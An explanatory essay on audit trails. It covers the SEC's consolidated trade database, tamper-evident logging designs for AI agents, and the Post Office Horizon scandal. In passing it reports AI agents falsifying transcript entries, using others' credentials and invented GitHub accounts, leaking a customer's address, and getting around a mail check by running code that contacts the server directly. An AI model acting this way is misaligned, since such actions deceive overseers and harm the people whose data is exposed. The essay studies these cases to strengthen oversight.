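The order numbers form what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a customer asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A logs the order as A17 and sends it to broker B as R52. Broker B reports receiving R52, logs it as B903 and sends it to an exchange as R88. The exchange reports that it sold the shares in R88. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, runs the database and links A17, R52, B903 and R88 under one identifier. A regulator can then trace the sale back to the customer's broker, or follow the order forward from the customer.

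Both parties to each handover have to report it, so omissions are visible in a way they wouldn't be in an isolated log. If broker B leaves out R52, broker A's report still shows that B received it.

A separate code identifies the customer. A one-way calculation derives it from the person's tax number, so someone who trades through five brokers has the same code at all of them. Regulators can use the code to trace one person's trading across the whole market, but they have to ask a broker for the person's name.

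### Which came first

Identifiers connect the events of one order, but regulators need accurate timestamps to compare different orders. Brokers have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within a tenth of a millisecond. The tolerance is one second for events entered by hand. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

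A tolerance of fifty milliseconds can leave it unclear which of two events came first. Suppose that broker A logs a customer's very large order to buy a share at 10:00:00.030, and broker B logs an order of its own to buy the same share at 10:00:00.070. The timestamps are too close together to establish who acted first. If B acted second, somebody may have tipped it off about the customer, whereas if it acted first, it could not have been reacting to the customer's order.

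In the logs, B's event comes 40 milliseconds after A's. But if A's clock is 30 milliseconds slow and B's is 20 milliseconds fast, both within the rules, then A actually received its order at .060 and B placed its order at .050. The clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, more than the recorded gap, so the logs show the two events in the wrong sequence.

An investigator who knows only that both firms kept to the rules cannot rule this out. Each clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, so the two may disagree by up to 100, and the logs establish the order of events only if their timestamps differ by more than that. If all errors within the tolerance are equally likely and the two clocks err independently, a recorded gap of 40 milliseconds gives the wrong order about 18% of the time. That might be good enough to open an inquiry, but hardly to convict anyone. Recording more decimal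 places does not help if the clock is wrong.

The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. Spread evenly over the main six-and-a-half-hour session, that is roughly 2.6 million events every 100 milliseconds.

The order numbers can sometimes establish the sequence of events when the clocks can't. Broker A must have sent R52 before broker B received it, even if their recorded times suggest otherwise. If B's recorded time is earlier than A's, a regulator can tell that their clocks disagree by at least that difference. When two unrelated orders reach the same exchange, a single clock there timestamps both, so the regulator can tell which order arrived first, though not which trader decided first.

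### Fourteen years to build

The SEC adopted the requirement as Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the database in 2016. The exchanges declared the database fully operational on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

The audit trail also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the first 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than expected, and the database now handles about ten times as many records a day as the 2016 plan assumed. That 2025 budget works out to around $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

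The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the database and have argued over who should pay for it. Each has one vote, and FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, which had let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail* (2025) describes the replacement the exchanges proposed that September, in which they promised not to pass on their share through new fees. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court within about a week.

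Later that month the SEC approved further cost-saving changes. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) puts the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. One of the changes allows the operators to delete data more than three years old. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, and an investigation of share trading that began that late would have to rely on whatever records the firms involved had kept.

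### Privacy

Critics also object to the database itself. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms and has led the opposition, calls it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that invites hackers and warrantless government surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In *Davidson v. Atkins*, investors are asking a federal court in Texas to end the data collection, arguing that it is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment and that the SEC had no authority to order it. In February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until July.

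In response, the SEC dropped the collection of social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and of most people's names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and allowed the operators to delete the personal details they already had.

This seems a sensible compromise. Regulators can still see that one customer placed a suspicious series of orders through several brokers, and a thief who copies the database gets no names. The compromise does not fully answer the constitutional objection, because the government still collects everyone's trades without suspecting them of anything and can get their names by asking. Brokers had to supply names on request long before the database existed, though.

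The database was still running in early December 2026, but its future owner was uncertain. On 20 November the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. Firms would report much the same information directly to the SEC, and Congress would fund the system. SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokers, had asked in June for government funding and control, and the American Securities Association has also welcomed the plan. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027. Funding from Congress would probably end the dispute over fees, but outright government ownership of the data might intensify the dispute over privacy.

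### No futures

The database covers shares and listed options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price). It does not cover futures, which a different regulator oversees. It would therefore not include the E-mini sale that began at 2:32 p.m. or any of Sarao's E-mini orders.

If the same crash happened again, the SEC could trace the selling of shares much faster than in 2010. It could see which customers, identified by code, sold first and through which brokers. But it still couldn't follow the arbitrage that carried the fall from Chicago to New York, because the audit trail leaves out the futures market, where the crash started. A trader's futures orders carry neither the same customer code nor a linked order number, so staff at the SEC and the CFTC would have to match them to the share orders by hand.

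### What AI agents would need

An AI agent's task can pass through several companies, much as an order passes through several brokers, and a shared record would help auditors follow it. In the email case from the beginning, both companies could log the same number for the request about the customer's delivery. An auditor could then join the two logs, as FINRA CAT joins two brokers' reports, and see that the second company's reply included the home address.

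The SEC can require such numbers because it has authority over every US exchange and broker, and customers cannot reach an exchange without going through a broker. No regulator has comparable authority over all the companies that run AI agents and all the systems those agents can reach. In the UK institute's test, the agent was able to open GitHub accounts under invented names. At Hugging Face, the agents got in using other people's credentials. An intruder has no reason to pass on an honest identifier, so a numbering scheme would work best for agents that already follow the rules.

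Share trading is also easier to describe. People can do only a few things to an order, and a form with fixed fields covers nearly all of them, whereas an agent can do whatever its tools allow. Companies could probably agree on a short list of events, such as handing a task to another agent, calling an outside service or receiving a person's approval. The list could include "sent an email", but that entry would leave out the text, which caused the harm in the email case. Even in share trading, a list of events leaves out reasons. It would record thousands of sell orders from a program like the mutual fund company's, but not the instruction to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume.

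A central store of everything that agents read and write would also be far more intrusive than a record of trades. A less intrusive system could follow the SEC's compromise on names. Companies would send only identifiers, event types and times to a shared database and keep the contents until an investigator had grounds to ask for them. This would also be cheaper. But the contents would stay with the companies under investigation, as Uber's and Tesla's data did, and the investigator would need some way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

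## How a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions is built

An investigator relying on a company's own log needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered it. Computer scientists developed a way to do this for ordinary logs in the 1990s, and in 2026 several groups adapted it to AI agents. The method makes later changes detectable but can't recover information that was never logged, so whoever builds the record must first decide what to include.

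### What to capture from the email

A language model acts by producing a request, such as a call to a mail tool with a recipient and a message, which ordinary software then carries out. A company can insert a checking layer between the model and that software. The layer reads every request, applies the company's rules and logs it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an architecture in which such a layer handles all policy-relevant traffic between agents, tools and data.

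In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), the software writes a log entry before each tool call and another afterwards, or an error entry if the call fails. A log of only completed calls would omit a blocked email, because that call never ran.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, specify eight fields for each event. Five describe the action itself: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. The others record where things came from, namely the documents and tool outputs the agent was working with, the versions of the code, and whoever delegated the task. For the version of the email case with two companies, the record might look like this:

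| Entry | Event | Where the software captures it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the customer file | Checking layer, around the database call | Query, data returned, employee who set the task |
| 2 | Agent asks the second company about the delivery | Checking layer, around the outside call | Request number, full reply, including the home address |
| 3 | Policy check blocks the first draft | Checking layer, before the mail tool runs | Recipient, full text, rule and its version, verdict |
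| 4 | Agent submits a second draft and the check holds it for approval | Checking layer, before the mail tool runs | Recipient, full text, verdict, link to entry 3 |
| 5 | Employee approves | Approval screen | Name, time, the text and warnings on the screen |
| 6 | Mail tool sends the email | Checking layer, after the tool finishes | Recipient, text as sent, mail server's receipt |

Entry 5 establishes whether the screen told the approver about the first attempt, and entries 3 and 4 preserve both drafts for comparison.

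The approval must also refer to one exact text. Case (2026) points out in *Operational Identity* that even when each record is correct, a system can follow an unwritten rule about when two records count as the same thing. Suppose the agent changes a sentence after the employee approves the draft. If the software still treats it as the same email, the log correctly records both the approval and the sending, but the employee never saw the text that was sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend approvals with a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, which would expose the mismatch.

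Designers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. Yu wants the log to preserve why the agent decided to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. These reasons are practical, but omitting the reasoning would be a considerable loss. Without the reasoning text, AISI's researchers could not have identified the bad arguments Mythos 5 used to dismiss the maintainer as simulated. It seems better to keep the reasoning where contracts allow, and to treat it as evidence of what the model wrote rather than of why it acted.

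### Writing the entry before the action

An entry can also get lost if the software saves it too late. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The checking layer allows the refund and the agent pays it. A moment later, the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data, including the refund entry.

Shaw tested a checking layer that saves each decision to disk before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it doesn't give one, and a setting the company chose in advance determines whether the action runs. If the setting is "fail closed", the action does not run. Otherwise it runs, and the software notes the gap in a separate journal.

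Across 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system, or filled its storage. Every decision that reached a client appeared in the log exactly once. This is good evidence for the design, although Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop. By default, the product lets actions run when the checking layer is unavailable, so a company that wants the stricter guarantee has to opt in.

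Saving first slows decisions somewhat. At low load, it took up about 45% of the time the server spent on each decision. One customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with 99% answered within half a second. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour needs one decision every six seconds, so one such log could serve about 350 of these agents.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

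In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The software has to write every entry in a standard format before hashing it, since an extra space or a different field order would change the hash without changing the meaning.

A toy function is enough to see how the chain works. Let a three-digit number stand for the text of each entry. To get the next hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 050, and the log has only three entries:

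| Entry | Number for its text | Hash in the log | Hash after someone alters entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check blocks the first draft | 312 | 662 | 888 |
| 2. Employee approves the second draft | 845 | 479 | 061 |
| 3. Mail tool sends the email | 261 | 614 | 688 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 1 from "blocked" to "allowed", which has the number 538. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 888, but the log contains 662. If the employee also replaces 662 with 888, the second hash no longer matches, because recalculating it from 888 gives 061 and the log contains 479. To hide the change, the employee would have to replace every later hash too.

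Deleting the approval also breaks the chain. Entry 3's hash would then be computed from 662, which gives 895 instead of 614. The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so someone could soon find a different text that produces the same hash. SHA-256 makes that kind of substitution impractical.

### Adding signatures

Anyone can calculate a hash, so an employee who can edit the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain. To make such tampering harder to hide, the checking layer signs each hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Database staff without access to the private key can still produce the sequence 888, 061, 688, but they can't produce valid signatures for it.

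Nian and colleagues rank how well a record is protected on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains, and signatures. They add that signing an old log cannot prove it was accurate when it was signed, because someone could have changed it earlier.

Signatures also protect the log only from people who lack the key. In a dispute between the email's recipient and the company, the company usually has both the log and the key.

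### Cutting off the end or starting again

A company that controls the log and the key can delete entry 3, leaving no sign in the log that the email went out. The remaining hashes, 662 and 479, still form a valid chain. The company can also alter entry 1, recalculate all the hashes and sign the new version. Neither change can be detected from the log alone.

The end of a log can also disappear by accident. In another part of the experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it in five runs. The logs lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

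*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. To rule out truncation, however, auditors also need to know from another source what the last hash should be.

An outside party can be that source. Suppose the company sends the value 614 to a timestamping service right after the email goes out. It doesn't need to send the email itself. The shortened log ends in 479 and the rebuilt one in 688, so an auditor can tell that neither is the log the company had at the time.

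For a busy agent, Bindschaedler and colleagues combine entries into batches. Their software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains, called a Merkle root. The company lodges

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

where M_t is the root of the current batch and R_(t−1) is the value lodged for the previous one. Anyone who removes a whole batch leaves a break in this sequence. In a batch of 1,024 entries, an auditor can check that a given entry belongs to it with only ten other hashes. Each entry's contents also have their own encryption key, so the company can open three entries for an investigator and keep the rest closed.

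The choice of outside party depends on who might dispute the record. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Companies that can agree on an auditor in advance can use a timestamping service or a public log of hashes. A public blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. Recording hashes on a public blockchain in batches of 100 cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

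In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different versions of the log to different people. Most of this is unsurprising given the cryptography. The low overhead is the more useful finding, because it removes a common excuse for not depositing the hashes.

The two companies in the email case could also hold hashes for each other, with each sending the other a hash of its log with every request and reply. The second company then couldn't remove the home address from its logged reply without the first company being able to detect the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which organisations exchange signed references to entries in each other's logs, along with a few non-sensitive details.

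Entries can be altered without detection until the company lodges the next hash. In logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events had no signed checkpoint covering them yet. The outside party holds only the hash, so if the company destroys its log, an auditor can prove that something is missing but cannot recover it. A full copy held elsewhere would solve this, but it would reduce privacy and might conflict with duties to delete personal data.

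### Where the address came from

The six entries list what happened but not which item depended on which. A provenance record adds those links. Most such records build on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that distinguishes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, such as a draft. An activity is something that happens to data, such as a policy check. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible, so the term covers people and organisations as well as AI agents.

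PROV also defines the links. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding types for tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Once programmers mark each tool function and wrap the model in a small piece of software, the system records the links automatically.

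For the email, a simplified graph looks like this, with arrows pointing from each item to what came out of it:

```
customer file ────┐
                  ├──> model call 1 ──> draft 1 ──> check ──> block
delivery reply ───┤                                             │
                  └──> model call 2 <───────────────────────────┘
                            │
                            └──> draft 2 ──> approval ──> sending ──> email
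```

The model calls, the check, the approval and the sending are activities, and the other items are entities. The full graph would also link the delivery reply to the second company's agent, and the approval to the employee.

An auditor can trace the email back through draft 2 to the second model call, which used both the customer file and the delivery reply. If the home address appears only in the delivery reply, it came from the second company.

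Once the first company knows that the second company's reply contained too much, it can also follow the graph forward to look for every other draft that used that reply. The graph records the block as an input to the second model call, so the auditor can see that the block was in the agent's context when it wrote draft 2, whereas a plain list would show only that draft 2 came later.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, an AI agent reviews simulation results and chooses how to print the next one. Each choice feeds into later decisions, so one error can spread through the rest of the part. The graph lets researchers trace the error back to the prompt or data where it started. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's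 sensors and the simulation was still under development.

A provenance graph cannot show which parts of a prompt a language model relied on. If the graph records that a model call used the delivery reply, this means only that the reply was in the prompt. If the address was also in the customer file, the graph contains two possible routes and no way to choose between them. Long prompts make this worse, because the graph links everything in the prompt to everything in the output. The graph can still rule out sources, because the model cannot have copied the address from a document it never received.

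### A missing field and an undecidable rule

However well a company protects its log, a missing field for approvals still leaves the approval rule undecidable. Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition about rules that software can check. Let π be a rule, F_π the set of fields needed to check it, and S_π the steps in the run that could provide evidence about it. If some field in F_π is missing from the recorded fields of every step in S_π, then

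π(L) = ⊥

where L is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable". The number of entries in L plays no part in the condition.

To check a rule such as "external email needs prior approval", an auditor needs to know who the recipient was, what the approval decision was, which email it applied to, and whether the decision came before the email was sent.

| What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approval of draft 2 at entry 5, sending of draft 2 at entry 6 | Complies |
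| Sending of draft 2 at entry 5, approval of draft 2 at entry 6 | Violates the rule |
| A refusal of draft 2 at entry 5, sending of draft 2 at entry 6 | Violates the rule |
| An approval at entry 5 that doesn't identify the email, sending at entry 6 | Undecidable |
| Sending of draft 2 and 10,000 other entries, but no field for approvals | Undecidable |

In the last case, the log would look the same whether the employee had approved the email or nobody had.

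Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from calling a field necessary. The proposition is also a little stricter than real rules. If the recipient were a colleague, the auditor would know that the email complied without knowing whether anyone had approved it. The result is still useful because a company can write down its rules, work out which fields they need, and test them on a sample log before the agent starts work.

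The same framework separates a log's coverage, the share of actions it includes, from its fidelity, how well it describes them. A log that lists all six steps of the email but keeps only two of every five fields needed to reconstruct them has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. A company that reports only coverage will make such a log look much better than it is.

### Evidence from existing software

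It is uncertain how far existing agent software falls short. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with a program that examines code without running it. The program reported 617 security problems and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

These are security findings, so they are at best a proxy for auditability. The argument that a system with unchecked inputs and poor authentication is unlikely to produce trustworthy records is plausible, but a project's security flaws don't show whether it keeps a log or how good that log is. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 of the findings fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. When the team scanned another project with a later version of the tool, automated sorting marked 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false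 positives.

A checking layer called Aegis provides more direct evidence that such checks add little delay. It intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

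Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Someone selected those attacks, so the perfect score doesn't establish how well Aegis would stop an attacker who knows how it works. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. An agent taking 600 actions an hour would trigger about seven false alarms an hour if its calls resembled the harmless ones in the test set.

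Members of the same research group developed both tools, and their experiments covered only open-source software. Aegis is also better at recording which component made a call than who delegated the task. The results are good evidence that it is practical for companies to keep signed records of an agent's actions, but weaker evidence that those records would be enough for an audit.

### The history before the email

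The six entries begin when an employee gives the agent a task. By then, somebody has already chosen the model, given the agent access to customer records and approved it for use. Ojewale and colleagues design an audit trail that includes these earlier decisions and covers a model from its training or selection to its deployment and monitoring.

The design has three parts. Small programs attached to training, deployment and monitoring software record events, a store links these events in a hash chain, and auditors read them with search and verification tools. Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the model, the dataset, the deployment and the two hashes that link the entry to the chain.

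Human decisions get their own entries. When someone approves a model or waives a safety requirement, the trail records who did it, why, and any conditions. In the email case, such entries could show which manager gave the agent access to every customer's file and for what purpose. Holding deployers responsible for their choices depends on this kind of evidence.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The customer complains months later, when the bank may have already changed the model, its instructions or the product information it uses. In many organisations, the details needed to investigate are spread across configuration files, test records and emails. With the trail, the bank could establish which version was running and who had approved it. The trail records the order of events but not their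 causes, so the bank would still have to investigate why the customer got bad advice.

The group built a small open-source library to demonstrate the design, and leaves it to later researchers to study how developers and auditors would use such trails. The design covers a model's life cycle much more than the details of a run. Nian and colleagues note that its events do not include retries, tool calls or delegation to other agents. A company would need both kinds of record, and could link them simply by putting the deployment's identifier in each of the agent's entries.

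### Actions that leave no entry

A checking layer records only what passes through it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, points out that checks on tool calls can miss some routes by which an agent's software acts. Suppose the office agent can also run code. It writes a short program that connects directly to the mail server and sends the customer's address. The log contains an entry for running code but none for sending an email, so a search for unapproved emails finds nothing.

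Hash chains do not help when an action was never logged, since there is no entry to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Shaw assumes that every action goes through the checking layer. The company has to close the other routes, for example by letting only the approved mail tool connect to the mail server. It can also compare the agent's log with the mail server's own list of messages. A message that appears only in the server's list would reveal the bypass.

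### Why rerunning the agent is no substitute

If the log is incomplete, giving the agent the same task again may not show what it did the first time. Rerunning often works with ordinary software, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and Luo and Leon-Garcia describe agents as choosing from a range of possible actions that depends on probability and context. The customer file or the second company's reply may also have changed since the first run, and the provider may have replaced the model.

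Reruns can still reveal a tendency. If the agent includes the home address in 14 of 20 attempts, the original disclosure was probably not a fluke. But reruns don't establish what the agent did the first time, and 20 attempts without the address wouldn't prove that the original email omitted it. The company therefore has to save the model's outputs as they are produced. Researchers have tried to work out from the final text alone which agent wrote what, but this recovers only part of a missing record.

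### Intact and false

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If OpenAI had chained and signed the transcript entries that its agents falsified, the chain would have passed every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit when an attacker controls the machine that writes the log. The design can then protect older entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

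Readers can also misinterpret an accurate log. In Shaw's fault tests, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client software would normally have stopped waiting. A reader who took "allowed" to mean "done" would wrongly conclude that some actions had happened. Shaw advises companies to read the log as a list of decisions and to combine it with a record of what actually ran.

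The best check on a false entry is a record that someone else made independently. The recipient has a copy of the email, the mail server has a receipt, and the second company has its own version of the delivery reply. If all of them match the agent's log, the log is probably right about what the email contained and where the address came from. These records help much less in checking the employee's name in entry 5. If someone else was using the employee's account, or the agent was, the chain would preserve the wrong name unchanged.

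## Records that name the wrong actor: the Post Office Horizon system and agents using human accounts

A log can be complete and unaltered and still name the wrong person. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran UK post office branches were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The figure comes from the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), though some press reports give it as the number prosecuted.

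Horizon recorded transactions and added them up, and people at the Post Office decided whom to accuse, so it was not an autonomous system. But its records listed things that software faults or the supplier's engineers had done as the work of branch staff, and the accused had almost no way to show this. An AI agent that works under an employee's login creates records with the same defect.

### How Horizon produced shortfalls

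Most British post offices are small shops run by subpostmasters, who work under contract to the Post Office. Around 2000 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in all its branches. Clerks entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted what the branch actually had. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

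A fault that raised Horizon's figure therefore created a shortfall even though no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. Horizon registered four deliveries totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found the same fault in the records of dozens of other branches.

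Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust".

### Entries that looked like the branch's own

Fraser also found that Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. They did this mainly to correct errors, and the subpostmasters' case did not depend on anyone at Fujitsu having stolen money. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. Fujitsu's witnesses changed their evidence about this access during the litigation, after a former engineer, Richard Roll, described what he and his colleagues had done.

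In the original Horizon, Fujitsu engineers could insert a transaction in two ways. Transactions inserted through a central server carried a counter number above 32, which no branch counter used, so an expert could recognise them. Those inserted through the branch's own counter looked like the branch's work and could carry the user name of whoever was logged in, so a reader of the log could not tell whether a clerk or an engineer had made them.

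The software could also act in a subpostmaster's name. In October 2012, the branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, lost its connection during a transaction that included a £76.09 phone bill. Horizon automatically reversed the bill payment, although the customer had paid. The Post Office's management data showed the reversal as the subpostmaster's own, and the Post Office charged him for it. He denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, compared the data with Fujitsu's more detailed logs and established that the system had made the reversal. She knew what to look for, but warned colleagues that other readers might not recognise system corrections even in the detailed logs.

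### Evidence the accused did not have

Fujitsu kept those detailed logs in an audit archive. Its contract allowed the Post Office a set number of extracts a year, and Fujitsu charged for more. The Post Office often demanded repayment or prosecuted without requesting the extract that might have shown what had happened.

Defendants who asked for the data could be refused or given only part of it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, was charged with stealing £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, but the Post Office supplied logs for only part of the period in question. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Fujitsu also had a log of known errors with thousands of entries, which the Post Office resisted disclosing even in the High Court case years later.

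In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told the public inquiry into the scandal, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. In August 2013 Clarke wrote that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults.

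### The presumption that computers work

Before Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its output. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this rule. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, according to Law Gazette.

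Since then, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

For a subpostmaster, it worked roughly like this:

1. The prosecutor produced Horizon's figure and the result of the cash count.
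2. The court presumed that Horizon's figure was right, so the difference looked like missing money.
3. The subpostmaster had to produce evidence that Horizon might be wrong.
4. That evidence was in Fujitsu's archive and error log. To argue for access, the subpostmaster needed to point to a fault, and finding a fault required access.

Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the same objection, that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. The prosecution still had to prove guilt in law, but the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as if the loss were certain. The court quashed 39 convictions.

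It is hard to say how much of the damage the presumption caused. Before Horizon, an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year, according to Computer Weekly. Between 1999 and 2015 there were more than 900 convictions, or over 50 a year. But the presumption came in at about the same time as Horizon's false shortfalls, and the Post Office could prosecute without involving the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Section 69 also gave defendants less protection than it seems to, since a signed certificate could satisfy it and Fujitsu would probably have signed one. Disclosing the error log would have helped defendants under either rule.

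In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some people who had stolen. Examining each case separately instead would have taken years, and in many of the older cases the evidence was gone.

### Reform in 2026

The government consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026, during debate on the Victims and Courts Bill, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. By March she had a more flexible version, recorded in the House of Lords transcript *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It would have abolished the presumption and let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable before accepting it.

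That version answers the main practical objection to reform, that nearly all evidence now passes through a computer. Prosecutors would have to prove that a phone or till worked only if that was in genuine dispute. Other countries are already stricter than England. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, gave the Lords examples from a list that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts still function.

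Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot had believed that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but according to Parallel Parliament he called it an "absurdity" to keep a presumption that everyone knows is often false.

So far the rules have not changed in this respect. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence. According to the committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June, members agreed that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is common law too, so a new rule could probably make prosecutors disclose more about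 a system but could not abolish the presumption. In September 2026 the government's web page still listed the call for evidence as closed, without an outcome.

Better disclosure would still be worthwhile. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, propose two stages. First, a party relying on computer evidence would hand over the documents that any well-run system should have, such as a list of known bugs, change records and security audits. If these documents revealed problems or did not exist, the party would then have to show that these failings could not have affected the evidence.

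A second example, besides Horizon, is the prosecution of nurses in Wales for inventing patients' blood glucose readings. The nurses' notes contained readings that were missing from the hospital's database, and prosecutors concluded that nobody had taken them. The case collapsed after it emerged that a technician from the meters' manufacturer had deleted data. As with Horizon, the record did not show what an outside engineer had done, and suspicion fell on the staff whose names were on the notes.

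### An agent with a manager's login

The easiest way to connect an AI agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's password or access key. TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, an opinion article by the software entrepreneur Petr Svoboda, describes the resulting log entry, which reads "Petr changed the production configuration" even though an agent made the change using some of Petr's permissions.

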